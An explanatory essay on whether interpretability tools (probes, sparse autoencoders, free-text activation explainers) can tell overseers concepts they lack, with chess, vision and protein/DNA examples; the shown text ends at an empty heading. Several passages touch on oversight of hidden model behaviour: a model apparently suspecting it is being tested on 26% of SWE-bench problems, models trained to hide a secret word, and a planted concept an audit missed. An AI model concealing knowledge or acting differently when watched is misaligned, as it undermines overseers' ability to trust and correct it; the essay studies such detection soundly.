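# Can an interpretability tool report knowledge its overseer does not already have?

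## What it would mean for a tool to tell its overseer something new

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers in a modern network until it does its task well, without anyone writing its rules by hand, and the people who ran the training usually cannot explain how the network works. Interpretability tools turn some of what happens inside into labels or sentences that a person can read. Researchers mostly test these tools on things they already know, because otherwise they could not check the answers. It is much less clear whether a tool can report something the network has learned and people have not.

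### From the model to the reader

Suppose a garage records the sound of every engine and runs the recordings through a neural network. The network outputs one number, the chance that the car will break down within a month, and the manager uses it to decide which cars to keep in the garage. One morning the network gives a healthy-looking car a 90% chance of breaking down, and the manager wants to know why.

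The network is the *target model*, the system whose insides she wants to read. As a recording passes through it, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called an *activation*, and passes it to the next layer. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares activations to neural activity in a brain, because they carry whatever the system is working with and are hard to read directly. An *explainer* is the model or procedure that turns an activation into words. Its output is the *report*, here perhaps "worn timing belt", and the *overseer* is the manager, who reads the report and acts on it. In Anthropic's tool, the target is a language model, and the explainer is a modified copy of it that writes a short text about each activation. When the target was completing a couplet, the explainer named "rabbit" as the coming rhyme before the target had written it.

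The simplest explainer is a *probe*. Researchers collect activations from recordings whose answer they already know (belt worn, belt sound) and fit a small classifier that predicts the answer from the activation. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) applied this method to a chess program that had learned by playing against itself. The concepts were all functions that people had specified in advance, some taken from the code of Stockfish 8, a conventional engine, and 116 written by the researchers. A probe can therefore give the manager a new fact about this car but not a new idea, because someone has to define the label before the probe is trained. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that a successful probe proves that the information is present in a decodable form, but not that the network uses it.

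Other tools begin with the activation and look for structure without labels. An activation can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number, and a *feature* is a direction in that space that a method treats as one unit of meaning. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare features to subatomic particles, which researchers posit to explain what they can see. The sparse autoencoder, a common method for finding features, rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. It needs no human labels, but it assumes that features are directions and that only a few are active at once. It also doesn't name the directions it finds.

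### What the overseer can lack

Sometimes the manager lacks only a fact. She already knows what a timing belt is, so three words are enough to tell her. Anthropic's staff likewise had the concept of a model suspecting a test, but they could not see from the transcripts how often it was happening. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, the texts from Anthropic's tool indicated that the target model suspected it was being tested on 26% of problems, compared with under 1% of the ordinary conversations examined. The texts sometimes contain invented details, so these are rates of reports, not of confirmed suspicions. A missing fact can still be very hard to obtain. In one thought experiment, a doctored camera shows a diamond in a vault, while the model represents the diamond as gone.

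Now suppose that the network responds to a faint unevenness between cylinders that no mechanic has singled out. A short report can't convey this. The explainer can write "rough idle", the nearest existing phrase, but that leaves out the specific unevenness. The manager lacks this concept but could learn it by ear from fifty recordings that have the unevenness and fifty that don't. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) defines a machine concept as a property whose value for any input is determined by some function of the machine. A person understands the concept to the extent that she can predict that value on new examples, so we can check what the manager has learned by testing her on new recordings. She might pass without being able to say what she is listening for.

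Worse, the property might depend on four hundred frequencies jointly, none of which means anything alone, so listening would not help. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a concept "alien" if the model's computation relies on it and nobody can effectively translate it into human terms. A researcher at a frontier lab, interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), imagined a system whose feats we could not understand even if it tried its best to explain them, much as a ten-year-old could not follow how a language model works. The comparison slightly understates the difficulty, because some ten-year-olds later learn how language models work.

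What a person can learn depends heavily on time and help. With a spectrum analyser and a free month, the manager might learn the four hundred frequencies after all. Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow for this in their Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The strong form is that people can understand everything important in the behaviour of any intelligence within some class of explanatory complexity, given enough time, good explanations and memory aids. The weak form is that they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi present the principle as a conjecture, offer no argument for its truth, and leave the class undefined. They think interpretability has little future if the weak form is false.

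The explainer can lack knowledge too. Suppose it is a language model whose training text barely touched on engines. The activation encodes the worn timing belt, but the explainer writes "metallic noise", so the manager learns nothing, although she would have understood the right report at once. The reverse failure is harder to notice. An explainer that has learned that this make of car wears out timing belts quickly may write "worn timing belt" without using the activation at all. The report is correct and new to the manager, but none of its information came from the target model.

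### Human concepts and machine concepts

Most of this fits in a diagram of two overlapping circles, H for the concepts people have and M for the concepts a machine has. The overlap, M ∩ H, holds the concepts they share. The garage's network presumably has no concept of a customer's patience, so that concept belongs to H − M. The remaining region, M − H, holds the concepts that only the machine has. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) uses this diagram in a study of teaching AlphaZero's chess concepts to grandmasters. It credits the diagram to the interpretability researcher Been Kim, whose 2022 talk *Beyond interpretability* set the goal of a language in which people could learn from AI. *Position* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) also starts from the premise that humans and machines have differing concepts.

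The worn belt is in the overlap, because both parties have the concept but only the target has the fact. The unevenness between cylinders is in M − H, and so are alien concepts, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw as a smaller region inside it. To give its reader a new concept, a tool would have to report something from M − H.

The size of M − H depends heavily on what counts as a concept. If any function of the machine counts, then "neuron 1383 fires" is a concept, and M − H is enormous in every network and mostly junk. Schut and colleagues define a concept more narrowly, as a unit of knowledge that one agent can pass to another to help it solve a task. This definition is more useful to an overseer, and under it, whether M − H contains anything at all is an empirical question. The diagram also treats H as one shared pool, but a report has a particular reader. Telling the manager something that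 every mechanic in town already knows is worthwhile, but it is a much smaller achievement.

### Olah's conjecture

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, which the safety researcher Evan Hubinger published in November 2019, is a well-known early statement of the worry that M − H will grow. It describes the thinking of Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI, and includes a graph of how easy models are to read against how strong they are. Very simple models, such as linear regression, are easy to read. Somewhat stronger models are much harder to read, and Olah's theory is that they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and use confused substitutes. Models become easier to read again as they get stronger still. For example, the image classifier InceptionV1 has cleaner concepts than the older AlexNet. Olah expected this improvement to continue until roughly human-level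 performance and then reverse, as models moved on to concepts "still crisp but now quite alien". Hubinger suspected that this final decline would occur only if the overseer were an unaided human.

Olah, commenting under Hubinger's post, called it a pretty accurate description, but Olah's comments there are milder than the word "alien" suggests. When asked where the Go program AlphaGo Zero would fall on the graph, Olah could offer only "wild speculation", but hoped that people could understand its abstractions with effort. Olah expected the downward slope to consist of learnable abstractions that are extremely useful once internalised but "take more and more effort to understand". Olah also gave a modest example, having learned a lot about telling dogs apart from studying image classifiers.

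Daniel Filan was not persuaded, arguing in a later review on the same page that a concept that is easy to understand can still be hard to find. People easily understand their own concepts, but neuroscientists still struggle to recover them from the wiring of a brain. Filan also noted that Go players had learned a good deal from the moves and win estimates of strong programs but, as far as Filan knew, nothing from looking inside them.

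Olah later said, in a reply to the forum post *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?*, that the graph came from a talk around 2017, recorded a "vague intuition", and shouldn't be taken too seriously. It was based on informal observations of image models. Several other things could have produced those observations, such as superposition, where a network represents more features than it has neurons. The post quotes the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, who doubted that the curve holds for language models at all, since one-layer language models are easier to interpret than large ones.

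Researchers have since tested parts of this conjecture, with inconsistent results. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, showed crowd workers images that strongly or weakly excite one unit of a network, then asked which of two new images would excite it more. More than 130,000 answers on nine models gave no sign that scale makes units easier to interpret. No model was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, so the improvement Olah described seems to have stopped at the model he used as an example.

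That measurement is flawed, though, because participants can apparently beat chance by elimination. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated the task for two of the models after replacing the strongly exciting examples with nearly uninformative ones. Participants should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% on one model and 53.6% on the other. Correcting for this reverses the ranking of the two. Colin and colleagues then ran a task that ruled out elimination, in which people had to click where a feature would fire in a new image. Four general-purpose vision models scored between 71 and 80, on a scale where chance is 50, and an ordinary supervised classifier of matching size scored 86. One explanation they offer is that the general-purpose models have developed "superhuman" features. They also found no significant correlation between readability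 and task performance, but this is weak evidence either way because, with only six models, even a correlation of −0.77 missed significance.

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) finds that smaller and weaker convolutional networks are usually harder to read, as the early part of the curve predicts. Two comparisons with human vision reach conflicting results, but both may well be right because they measure different things. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) looks at which parts of an image drive the decision and finds that image classifiers have become less like human vision as their accuracy rose. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) finds that as vision models improve, they become more like one another and, when their internal responses are compared with brain scans, more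 like the human visual cortex.

For language models, the most informative result is probably in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026), which counted neurons that respond alike in independently trained models of up to 30 billion parameters. According to its fitted curves, when the number of neurons grows tenfold, the number of shared neurons grows only three- to fivefold. The shared neurons become more selective as models grow, while the rest stay less selective. A bigger network therefore has more crisp concepts, but also a larger proportion of neurons that could represent alien concepts or could just be tangled, and counting them can't show which. Madsen and colleagues, at the company Guide Labs, found that the match with human concepts improved over a thousandfold range of computing power. But they had trained their models on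 a library of about 33,000 human-readable concepts, so this mostly tests how well a model can learn H.

The most dramatic wording comes from chess research, but the support for it is rather thin. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) describes a drift toward alien representations in a network of grandmaster strength. Human concepts such as knight outposts could be detected with up to 85% accuracy in early layers and typically 50–65% in a late one. The concept may no longer be needed in a late layer, where the network is settling on a move. Comparing layers of one network also shows little about how strong networks differ from weak ones. The turn that Olah placed beyond human-level performance remains close to untested.

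### What would count as a yes

A tool tells its overseer something new if its report is true, neither the explainer nor the overseer already knew it, and the overseer can understand or use it.

For a report to be true, the activation has to support it. If the report is about the engine, it also has to be true of the engine, because an explainer can faithfully pass on a network's mistake. The manager's feeling of having understood doesn't show that either condition is met. In experiments by Colin and colleagues, the model whose features people described most confidently was among the least readable of the six.

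To rule out the explainer's prior knowledge, one can give it the recording and the make of the car, withhold the activation, and see whether it writes the same thing. Ruling out the manager's prior knowledge is easier, because one can ask her before she reads the report. She understands the report if she can then predict the property in engines she has not yet heard. She can also use a report without understanding it. For example, she can keep a car in after reading that its engine shows the same unnamed pattern as the last eleven cars that broke down, even though this explains nothing to her.

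## Dictionaries of features and where their labels come from

A sparse autoencoder could well have picked out the pattern that the manager's eleven broken-down cars had in common. But it would have given her only a number, say feature 4,071, and a measure of how strongly that feature is present in each recording. Somebody would still have to work out what feature 4,071 represents. That is a separate job from finding the feature, and a tool can do one well and the other badly.

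### Finding features

Write $x$ for an activation and $d_1$ to $d_N$ for the $N$ directions in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. *PairSAE* (2026), which applies the method to models that predict how proteins fold together, gives the usual construction. In slightly different notation it is

$$f(x) = \sigma(Wx + c), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is the strength of feature $i$, the function $\sigma$ turns negative strengths into zeros, and $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt activation. Training adjusts $W$, $c$, $b$ and the directions to make a loss small, on average, over a large collection of activations:

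$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{N} |f_i(x)|$$

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activation. The second is a penalty on the features in use, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The penalty makes training favour directions that let the autoencoder rebuild each activation from only a few features. Without it, the autoencoder could use thousands of features at once to rebuild everything, and the individual features could be meaningless.

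Many recent autoencoders use a set number of features at a time instead of penalizing feature use. One for ESMC, a large protein language model, has 16,384 features and uses exactly 64 of them at each position in a protein, according to *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026).

An autoencoder's loss does not include words or labels. Gujral, a researcher who has trained autoencoders on protein models, told MIT News in August 2025 that nobody trains autoencoders to be interpretable, but that rewarding sparsity turns out to make them so.

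A dictionary's features may describe the data and have little to do with the model. Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, tested this on ESM-2, a small protein language model trained to guess missing amino acids in known proteins, which are chains of amino acids. They expanded the 320 numbers at each layer into 10,240 features, then did the same for a copy of ESM-2 whose weights they had shuffled at random. The shuffled copy's dictionaries had no features that matched a known biological concept, but hundreds that each matched a single type of amino acid. So the simplest features can come from the data alone, and only the richer ones are good evidence of something the model learned.

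### What a dictionary misses

Suppose one car in a million has a cracked flywheel, and the garage's network has learned to recognise the sound. The dictionary will probably have no feature for this fault, however reliably the network detects it. If a concept adds a vector of length $a$ to the activation whenever it is present, and it is present in a fraction $p$ of the inputs, then leaving it out of the dictionary adds roughly $p a^2$ to the average loss, ignoring the sparsity penalty. The dictionary has room for only $N$ features, and training tends to fill it with those that reduce the loss most. For the flywheel to matter as much to the loss as a fault found in one car in ten, its vector would have to be about 316 times as long.

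The frequencies that matter are those in the dictionary's training data, which can differ greatly from the target's. If the manager trains the dictionary on this winter's recordings, it will have no features for faults that occur only in summer heat, even if the network learned them years ago. The interpretability company Goodfire had to choose training data for a dictionary for Evo 2, a DNA model that the Arc Institute trained on genomes from all domains of life. Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* explains that the dictionary needed far less data than the model had, so the team could use only high-quality reference genomes. They mixed bacterial and similar DNA evenly with DNA from organisms such as animals and plants, to get both features specific to each group and features common to the two. These choices seem sensible, but anything Evo 2 learned mainly from lower-quality genomes may have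 no feature.

A dictionary with a quota of 64 features also loses information when a position in a protein involves 70, because it drops the weakest six. Goodfire's autoencoder pools the quota over a batch of inputs, so complicated positions can use more features and simple ones fewer.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe the coverage gaps as unpredictable, and in one audit an autoencoder missed a concept that researchers had deliberately planted in a language model. The usual summary figure, the share of variance left unexplained, isn't much help in finding these gaps because it is an average over all inputs. *RumiFold* (2026), which describes a language model taught to fold proteins, reports that one of its autoencoders leaves 9% of the variance unexplained on proteins it had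 not seen. A rare concept that decides the model's output on a handful of proteins could fall entirely within that 9%.

Probes give some indirect evidence that dictionaries lose information. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that autoencoders tend to do worse than probes at recovering known properties. When a probe finds a property and no feature matches it, the activation contained the information and the dictionary lost it or scattered it over many features. A probe needs a label, so this comparison can't show that a dictionary lacks a feature for a concept people don't have.

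### Naming features

To name a feature, someone looks at the inputs on which it is strongest and asks what they have in common. The manager would play the twenty recordings where feature 4,071 is strongest. If all twenty cars have a worn belt, she writes "worn belt". If they all have the faint unevenness between cylinders, she may hear nothing in common and write "unclear". Or she may notice that fifteen of them are diesels and write "diesel", which is worse than "unclear" because it is wrong. In either case the dictionary contains the right feature, and her vocabulary limits only the label.

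Biologists can often label features using databases in which curators have already marked what is known about each protein. Simon and Zou took 50,000 proteins from one such database, Swiss-Prot, and turned its annotations into 433 concepts. For each pair of feature and concept, they computed precision (the share of the feature's activations that fall inside regions marked with the concept) and recall (the share of those regions in which the feature fires at least once). They combined the two into an F1 score, which is high only if both are high. With a threshold of 0.5, up to 2,548 features in a layer matched at least one concept, compared with at most 46 neurons. But across all layers, Swiss-Prot concepts labelled less than 20% of the features.

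*RumiFold* used a much longer list, with 562 concepts that apply to single positions and 8,714 that apply to whole proteins. It also used a stricter rule, labeling a feature only if it predicts the concept on new proteins better than an untrained dictionary does. Under this rule, 13.7% of features get a label, compared with 1.1% in the untrained dictionary. The true share is probably higher, because the test counts a feature's prediction as wrong when the annotation is missing. Some of the remaining features may stand for concepts that people lack, but the test can't distinguish these from features that stand for known biology no curator has entered, or from features that mean nothing.

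A successful match can still produce a label that omits most of what the feature picks out. Feature 7653 in Simon and Zou's dictionary fires on two positions in a family of enzymes called tyrosine recombinases. The marked region is hundreds of amino acids long, so recall would be only 0.011 if counted by amino acid, but it is 1.0 when counted by region, and the feature gets its label. Counting by region is reasonable, but the label "tyrosine recombinase" names the whole region and doesn't mention the two positions. In another case, three features matched the same concept, a barrel-shaped structure in one family of bacterial receptors. One was specific to that family, with an F1 of 0.998. The other two fire on barrel structures in general, and received the narrower name because they also fire on the barrel in that family.

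The lists are short compared with the number of things there are to name. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* points out that one standard catalogue of short functional patterns in proteins had only about 350 entries in 2025.

Language models have a much larger vocabulary than any one database. Simon and Zou had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write descriptions for 1,200 features, and one description identified a type of helix that Swiss-Prot does not annotate. But biologists already had a name for this helix, so the description stayed within H, the concepts people have. For ESMC, a team of GPT-5 agents has since labelled all 16,384 features. Eleven familiar categories, such as binding sites, structural motifs and membrane association, cover all but 271 of them.

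A database search can return nothing, but a language model asked to describe a feature will almost always write a description. The existence of labels therefore doesn't show that biologists already have a concept for nearly everything in ESMC. For example, in the published table of labels, *ESMC SAE Features*, the label for feature 9 covers certain positions in the repeats of collagen, water-repelling helices that cross cell membranes, and stretches rich in proline and glycine. This label fits two explanations equally well. The autoencoder may have put unrelated patterns into one feature, or the patterns may share a property that ESMC uses and biologists have never named, which GPT-5 described with the nearest existing words.

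Labels can also be wrong. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* gives the example of a label that sounds coherent but places a pattern at only one end of the protein chain, when the feature fires at both ends. The paper's remedy is to turn each label into a falsifiable prediction and test it.

### Scoring the labels

Nobody can check hundreds of thousands of labels by hand. The best-known way to score them automatically comes from OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Steven Bills and colleagues, May 2023), which labelled single neurons in GPT-2, an early language model. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) extended automatic labelling to autoencoder features on a very large scale.

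In the original method, GPT-4 reads passages of text and the neuron's activation on each token (a word or part of a word), then writes a short explanation. A language model then uses only the explanation and the text of a passage to guess the activation on each token. The score is the correlation between the guesses and the real activations. The manager could do the same by giving a second mechanic her label and some recordings, and asking how strongly feature 4,071 is present in each.

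Most of the explanations scored poorly. Of 307,200 neurons, just over 1,000, or about one in 300, had an explanation that scored at least 0.8, and OpenAI found most of those neurons not very interesting. It also found many interesting neurons that GPT-4 explained poorly. The team suggested, among other possible reasons, that a neuron might represent several concepts at once, or "single concepts that humans don't understand or have words for".

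It is tempting to treat the low scores as a map of these nameless concepts, but they can't serve as one. Write $s(z)$ for the score of a label $z$, and $z^*$ for the best label that anyone could write. The experiment measures $s(z)$ for one label, and from this it follows only that

$$s(z^*) \geq s(z)$$

A low score therefore gives only a low lower bound on $s(z^*)$. Showing that a feature has no name would require an upper bound on $s(z^*)$ over every description a person might give, and a failed search doesn't provide one. Even $z^*$ might score badly if the model that guesses the activations is too weak to apply it.

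OpenAI's own results suggest that the low scores had several causes. Human-written explanations were better than GPT-4's, and stronger explainer models scored higher on average, so some of the low scores came from poor explanations. Scores also rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and used them to revise its explanations. But changing the studied network's activation function and retraining it raised scores too, so the neurons themselves must have been part of the problem. Some of the remaining low scores could still come from concepts that people have no name for. Stronger evidence of such a concept, which correlation scores alone can't provide, would be a feature that people can learn to predict from examples even though no description of it scores well.

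A high-scoring label can still be inaccurate. The research group EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad, but it catches every case where the feature fires, and scoring by simulated activations tends to favour broad labels. One alternative is to give a model the label and a mixture of texts and ask which texts the feature fires on, so that false positives count against the label. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested OpenAI's highest-confidence explanations by checking whether each neuron fires on all and only the texts that fit its explanation, and whether it plays the stated role in the model's computation. The explanations had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect of the kind described.

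In biology, the scoring can have human vocabulary built into it. Simon and Zou had Claude describe each feature using the database entries of about 40 proteins, then predict from other proteins' entries how strongly the feature would fire on them. The median correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.72. But a feature that tracks something absent from the entries could hardly score well under this procedure, whatever its label. Claude also predicted only the highest activation in each protein, so a label that correctly identified the proteins could still be wrong about where in them the feature fires.

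### Discoveries in biology models

The strongest case that people have learned something new from these tools is in biology. The models there learn from sequences that nobody can read fluently, and researchers can check the results against databases and in laboratories.

Simon and Zou made their discoveries by looking closely at apparent mistakes. Feature 939 fires on one amino acid in the Nudix box, a short pattern found in a family of enzymes. All but one of the proteins on which it fired strongly had the Nudix annotation in Swiss-Prot. They looked up the remaining protein in a second database, InterPro, and found a Nudix motif recorded there. Feature 436 similarly led them to a missing annotation for another enzyme region, peptidase S1. Both labels came from Swiss-Prot's curators, who had already applied them to other proteins, and the findings were new only to Swiss-Prot, because other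 databases already had them. Another feature suggested where certain bacterial enzymes bind a sugar compound and magnesium, in proteins with no binding sites on record. That would be a more valuable discovery, but Simon and Zou say it still needs validation.

A second database can confirm a feature only if it has an entry for the concept. The Nudix box could be confirmed this way because it was already known. No database has an entry for an alien concept, one that nobody has thought of, so we can learn little from a list of confirmed cases about how many alien concepts there are.

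The method scales. In *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features*, Silberg, Simon and Zou (2025) automatically identified at least 491 missing annotations in CATH, a database that classifies protein structures. They also used features to match at least 8,077 unannotated proteins, encoded in DNA collected directly from the environment, to already characterised proteins. These are again facts in existing terms, but there are many more of them than a curator could find by hand.

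The largest project of this kind is the ESM Atlas, which the research organisation Biohub built from ESMC's features. It groups 6.8 billion protein sequences by relationships that ESMC has learned. Biohub (2026) reports that the Atlas shows connections missing from existing databases, including evolutionary links between gene-editing enzymes on distant branches of life. In an interview for Benchling's *Behind the Model*, a Biohub engineer describes a protein called TMEM65, which resembled ion transporters in the Atlas, and separate studies have confirmed that it transports ions. Those studies give better support than a second database does. However, a biologist can still state the fact in a sentence, since "ion transporter" is a textbook term.

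Work on nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, may yield something closer to a new concept. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* reports that features associated with high heat resistance pointed to known stabilising amino acids and to candidates that nobody had characterised. Experts had to interpret each feature by hand. If the candidates prove to be stabilising, biologists will at first have a list of positions that matter, and they will have a new concept only if someone then finds what those positions have in common.

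The published features of Evo 2, a model of raw DNA, are mostly familiar. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* lists features for the boundaries between the coding and non-coding parts of genes, the sites where regulatory proteins bind, elements of protein structure, and prophages, which are viral genomes lodged in the DNA of bacteria. Researchers found these features by starting from a known concept and searching for a feature that fires where it occurs, so the search couldn't return anything unfamiliar. *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* also evaluates Evo 2's features against human annotations. The features beat the raw activations on 42 of 55 tests, which is good evidence that the dictionary recovers concepts people already have.

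The prophage feature, number 19746, is the most interesting of them because it also fires on some stretches that standard software had not marked as viral and that contain genes typical of prophages. *LAMBDA* (Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026) tested it independently on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. In some genomes it fired cleanly on the prophages, and in others it was noisy or fired elsewhere. Its average score was 0.636 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier trained on Evo 2's activations scored 0.680, and the best conventional tool scored about 0.79.

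Lindsey and colleagues also examined 305 regions that at least two DNA models had flagged as viral but that the reference data did not list. These flags came from classifiers built on the models, not from the autoencoder, but they suggest roughly how many surprising reports hold up when checked. The team reviewed the regions by hand and judged 22 to be likely prophages and another 92 to be possible ones. Many of the rest appeared to be other kinds of mobile DNA, which moves between genomes much as viruses do. The models may have misclassified these regions, or their category of viral DNA may be slightly broader than the human one.

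The label "prophage" may not quite fit feature 19746 either. Bacteria store snippets of DNA from past viral infections, and the feature fires on these snippets, which fits the label. But it also fired when researchers replaced them with scrambled sequences that had never been part of any virus. The feature might stand for something like "a place where viral DNA belongs", a slightly different concept that a model could also learn, as far as I can tell from the biology.

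The Alzheimer's study is the most ambitious of these cases because it tried to explain how an already useful model worked. The company Prima Mente had trained a model called Pleiades on DNA, including the loose fragments that circulate in blood, and a classifier built on it could detect Alzheimer's disease from blood samples. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes what the two companies found inside the model. Probes showed that Pleiades encoded both the length of a fragment and its methylation, a chemical marking that earlier research had linked to Alzheimer's. To see which the classifier relied on, the researchers trained an autoencoder and estimated each feature's effect on the diagnosis. The team had expected methylation to dominate, but nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated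 strongly with fragment length.

They then tested the idea without the model. They computed seven statistics of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 measurements. They kept the 11 most consistently useful ones and fitted a simple formula to data from 81 people. On 25 people from a separate study, the formula scored 0.78, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Similar formulas scored 0.55 using methylation and 0.54 using the cells of origin.

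The companies' hypothesis is promising, but its one test included only 25 people, so these numbers are very uncertain. The 95% intervals are 0.56 to 0.95 for fragment length and 0.29 to 0.79 for methylation, so the data don't firmly establish that length is the better signal. Goodfire also acknowledges that fragment length might track some confounding factor instead of the disease.

If the finding holds up, it will be new, but expressed in existing concepts. Goodfire's researchers named the features by comparing them with a quantity that anyone can measure, and cancer researchers were already studying fragment lengths in blood. Somebody who knew that work could have tried the same measurements on Alzheimer's without examining a neural network. But apparently nobody had done so systematically, and a blood sample can be measured in a great many ways. Goodfire calls the contribution "hypothesis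 triage", which seems about right.

The nine features may represent more than their shared label, "fragment length", describes. They respond to length in different ways, and Goodfire suspects that Pleiades encodes it in a more complicated way than the label suggests. Some of the lengths that the model represents most distinctively match known biology, such as 167 base pairs, the amount of DNA wrapped around one spool of protein plus the connecting piece. Others have no such explanation yet. The simple formula uses averages, percentiles and similar statistics, so if the model uses a property of the lengths that nobody has named, "fragment length" leaves it out, just as "rough idle" left out the unevenness between the cylinders.

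## Explainers that write free text about activations

Some explainers are language models that take an activation as input and write a phrase or a few paragraphs about it, without using a dictionary of features. They can combine any words in their vocabulary, so they can describe something that is not on anyone's list. But someone first has to train them to read activations, and nobody can supply correct descriptions for that training when the ideas are ones nobody has had.

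### Patching an activation into a prompt

A language model turns each token of its input into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and then updates that list layer by layer. The updated list at a middle layer, called an activation, has the same length as an embedding, so it can take an embedding's place. Researchers can run the model on some text, copy one activation, and give the model a second prompt such as "Describe the following: X", with the activation replacing the embedding of X. The model treats the activation as if it were the embedding of a word, and the text it writes is the report.

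Patchscopes and SelfIE, two methods from 2024, work roughly this way. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) point out in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* that both methods need little preparation and can produce whole phrases. Simpler methods that score one vocabulary item at a time may return only "black" when the activation represents a black hole.

The weakness is that the model has not been trained to read activations as input. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started from an unmodified copy of the target, it produced nonsense because it had never been given a middle-layer activation in place of a word. Gong and colleagues also cite evidence that familiar word associations can override the activation. For example, after writing "worn timing", a model might write "belt" regardless of what the activation encodes.

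### Training on questions with known answers

One remedy is to train the explainer, as LatentQA (Pan et al., 2024) does with pairs of questions and answers. Researchers give a chat model an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and collect its activations while it converses. They then train a second model to answer questions about those activations, such as "What is the assistant's tone?" They know the right answers because they wrote the instruction.

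Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained explainers on a much wider range of questions. An activation oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the target. Its prompt contains the number of the layer that the activations came from, a row of question marks as placeholders, and a question in ordinary words. If $h_i$ is what the oracle computes at placeholder $i$ in an early layer, and $v_i$ is the target's activation, the oracle continues from

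$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \, \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

The fraction keeps the direction of $v_i$ and sets its length to 1. Multiplying by $\lVert h_i \rVert$ then gives it the same length as $h_i$. Activations from different layers can differ a lot in length, and this rescaling lets the oracle accept any of them without adjustment. Karvonen and colleagues add the activation to $h_i$ instead of overwriting it because overwriting made the vectors grow excessively during training.

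The training set has about a million examples of three kinds. Some are Pan and colleagues' questions about instructions. Others come from seven existing classification datasets, rewritten as yes-or-no questions such as whether a film review is positive. The rest use ordinary text. In these, the oracle receives activations from up to 20 consecutive tokens and has to write up to 20 tokens that came just before or after them.

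The oracles can answer questions quite unlike these. Karvonen and colleagues tested them on 20 models, each of which other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle had never seen activations from a fine-tuned model, and the secret appeared nowhere in the prompt. It named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. So an explainer can report a fact that nobody trained it to report. But the secrets were words like "gold" and "moon", so the overseer already had the concepts and only lacked knowledge of which word was the secret.

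The training data is a serious limit for unfamiliar concepts, because the oracle is trained only on correct answers that people could have given. Researchers had to know the answers to the first two kinds of question in advance. The text-prediction task doesn't require researchers to write answers, but its answers still come from text that people wrote.

A small experiment illustrates what an explainer may do when asked about a concept outside its trained vocabulary. In *Neurons to Words* (2025), Puglisi, Valdés and Metzger trained a language model to describe the first layer of a network that reads handwritten digits. Nearly all its training labels counted seven shapes: vertical lines, horizontal lines, two kinds of diagonal, checkerboards, ellipses and corners. They then asked it about curves, which were not among the seven. For a 0, it reported two curves and pointed to an ellipse, which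 is reasonable. For a 6, it reported six curves, more than the prompt allowed, and pointed to a horizontal line and two diagonals. Puglisi and colleagues count both answers as signs of generalisation, but in the second, the explainer seems to have used the nearest words it had because it had no training on the right concept.

Training can teach an explainer to leave out a concept. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained oracles on activations from models that were hiding a word, expecting the oracles to become specialists in those models. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original model named the hidden word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on models with a different secret and only 35% for oracles trained on a model with the same secret. A probe could still find the word inside the oracles that failed to say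 it. One plausible explanation is that the word was present in every training example, so it never helped the oracle tell one right answer from another. If so, this kind of explainer may be worst at reporting the concepts that its target model uses constantly.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) objects that explainers of this kind mix information from the activation with knowledge they already had. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could raise or lower their own oracles' scores by 10%.

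### Natural language autoencoders

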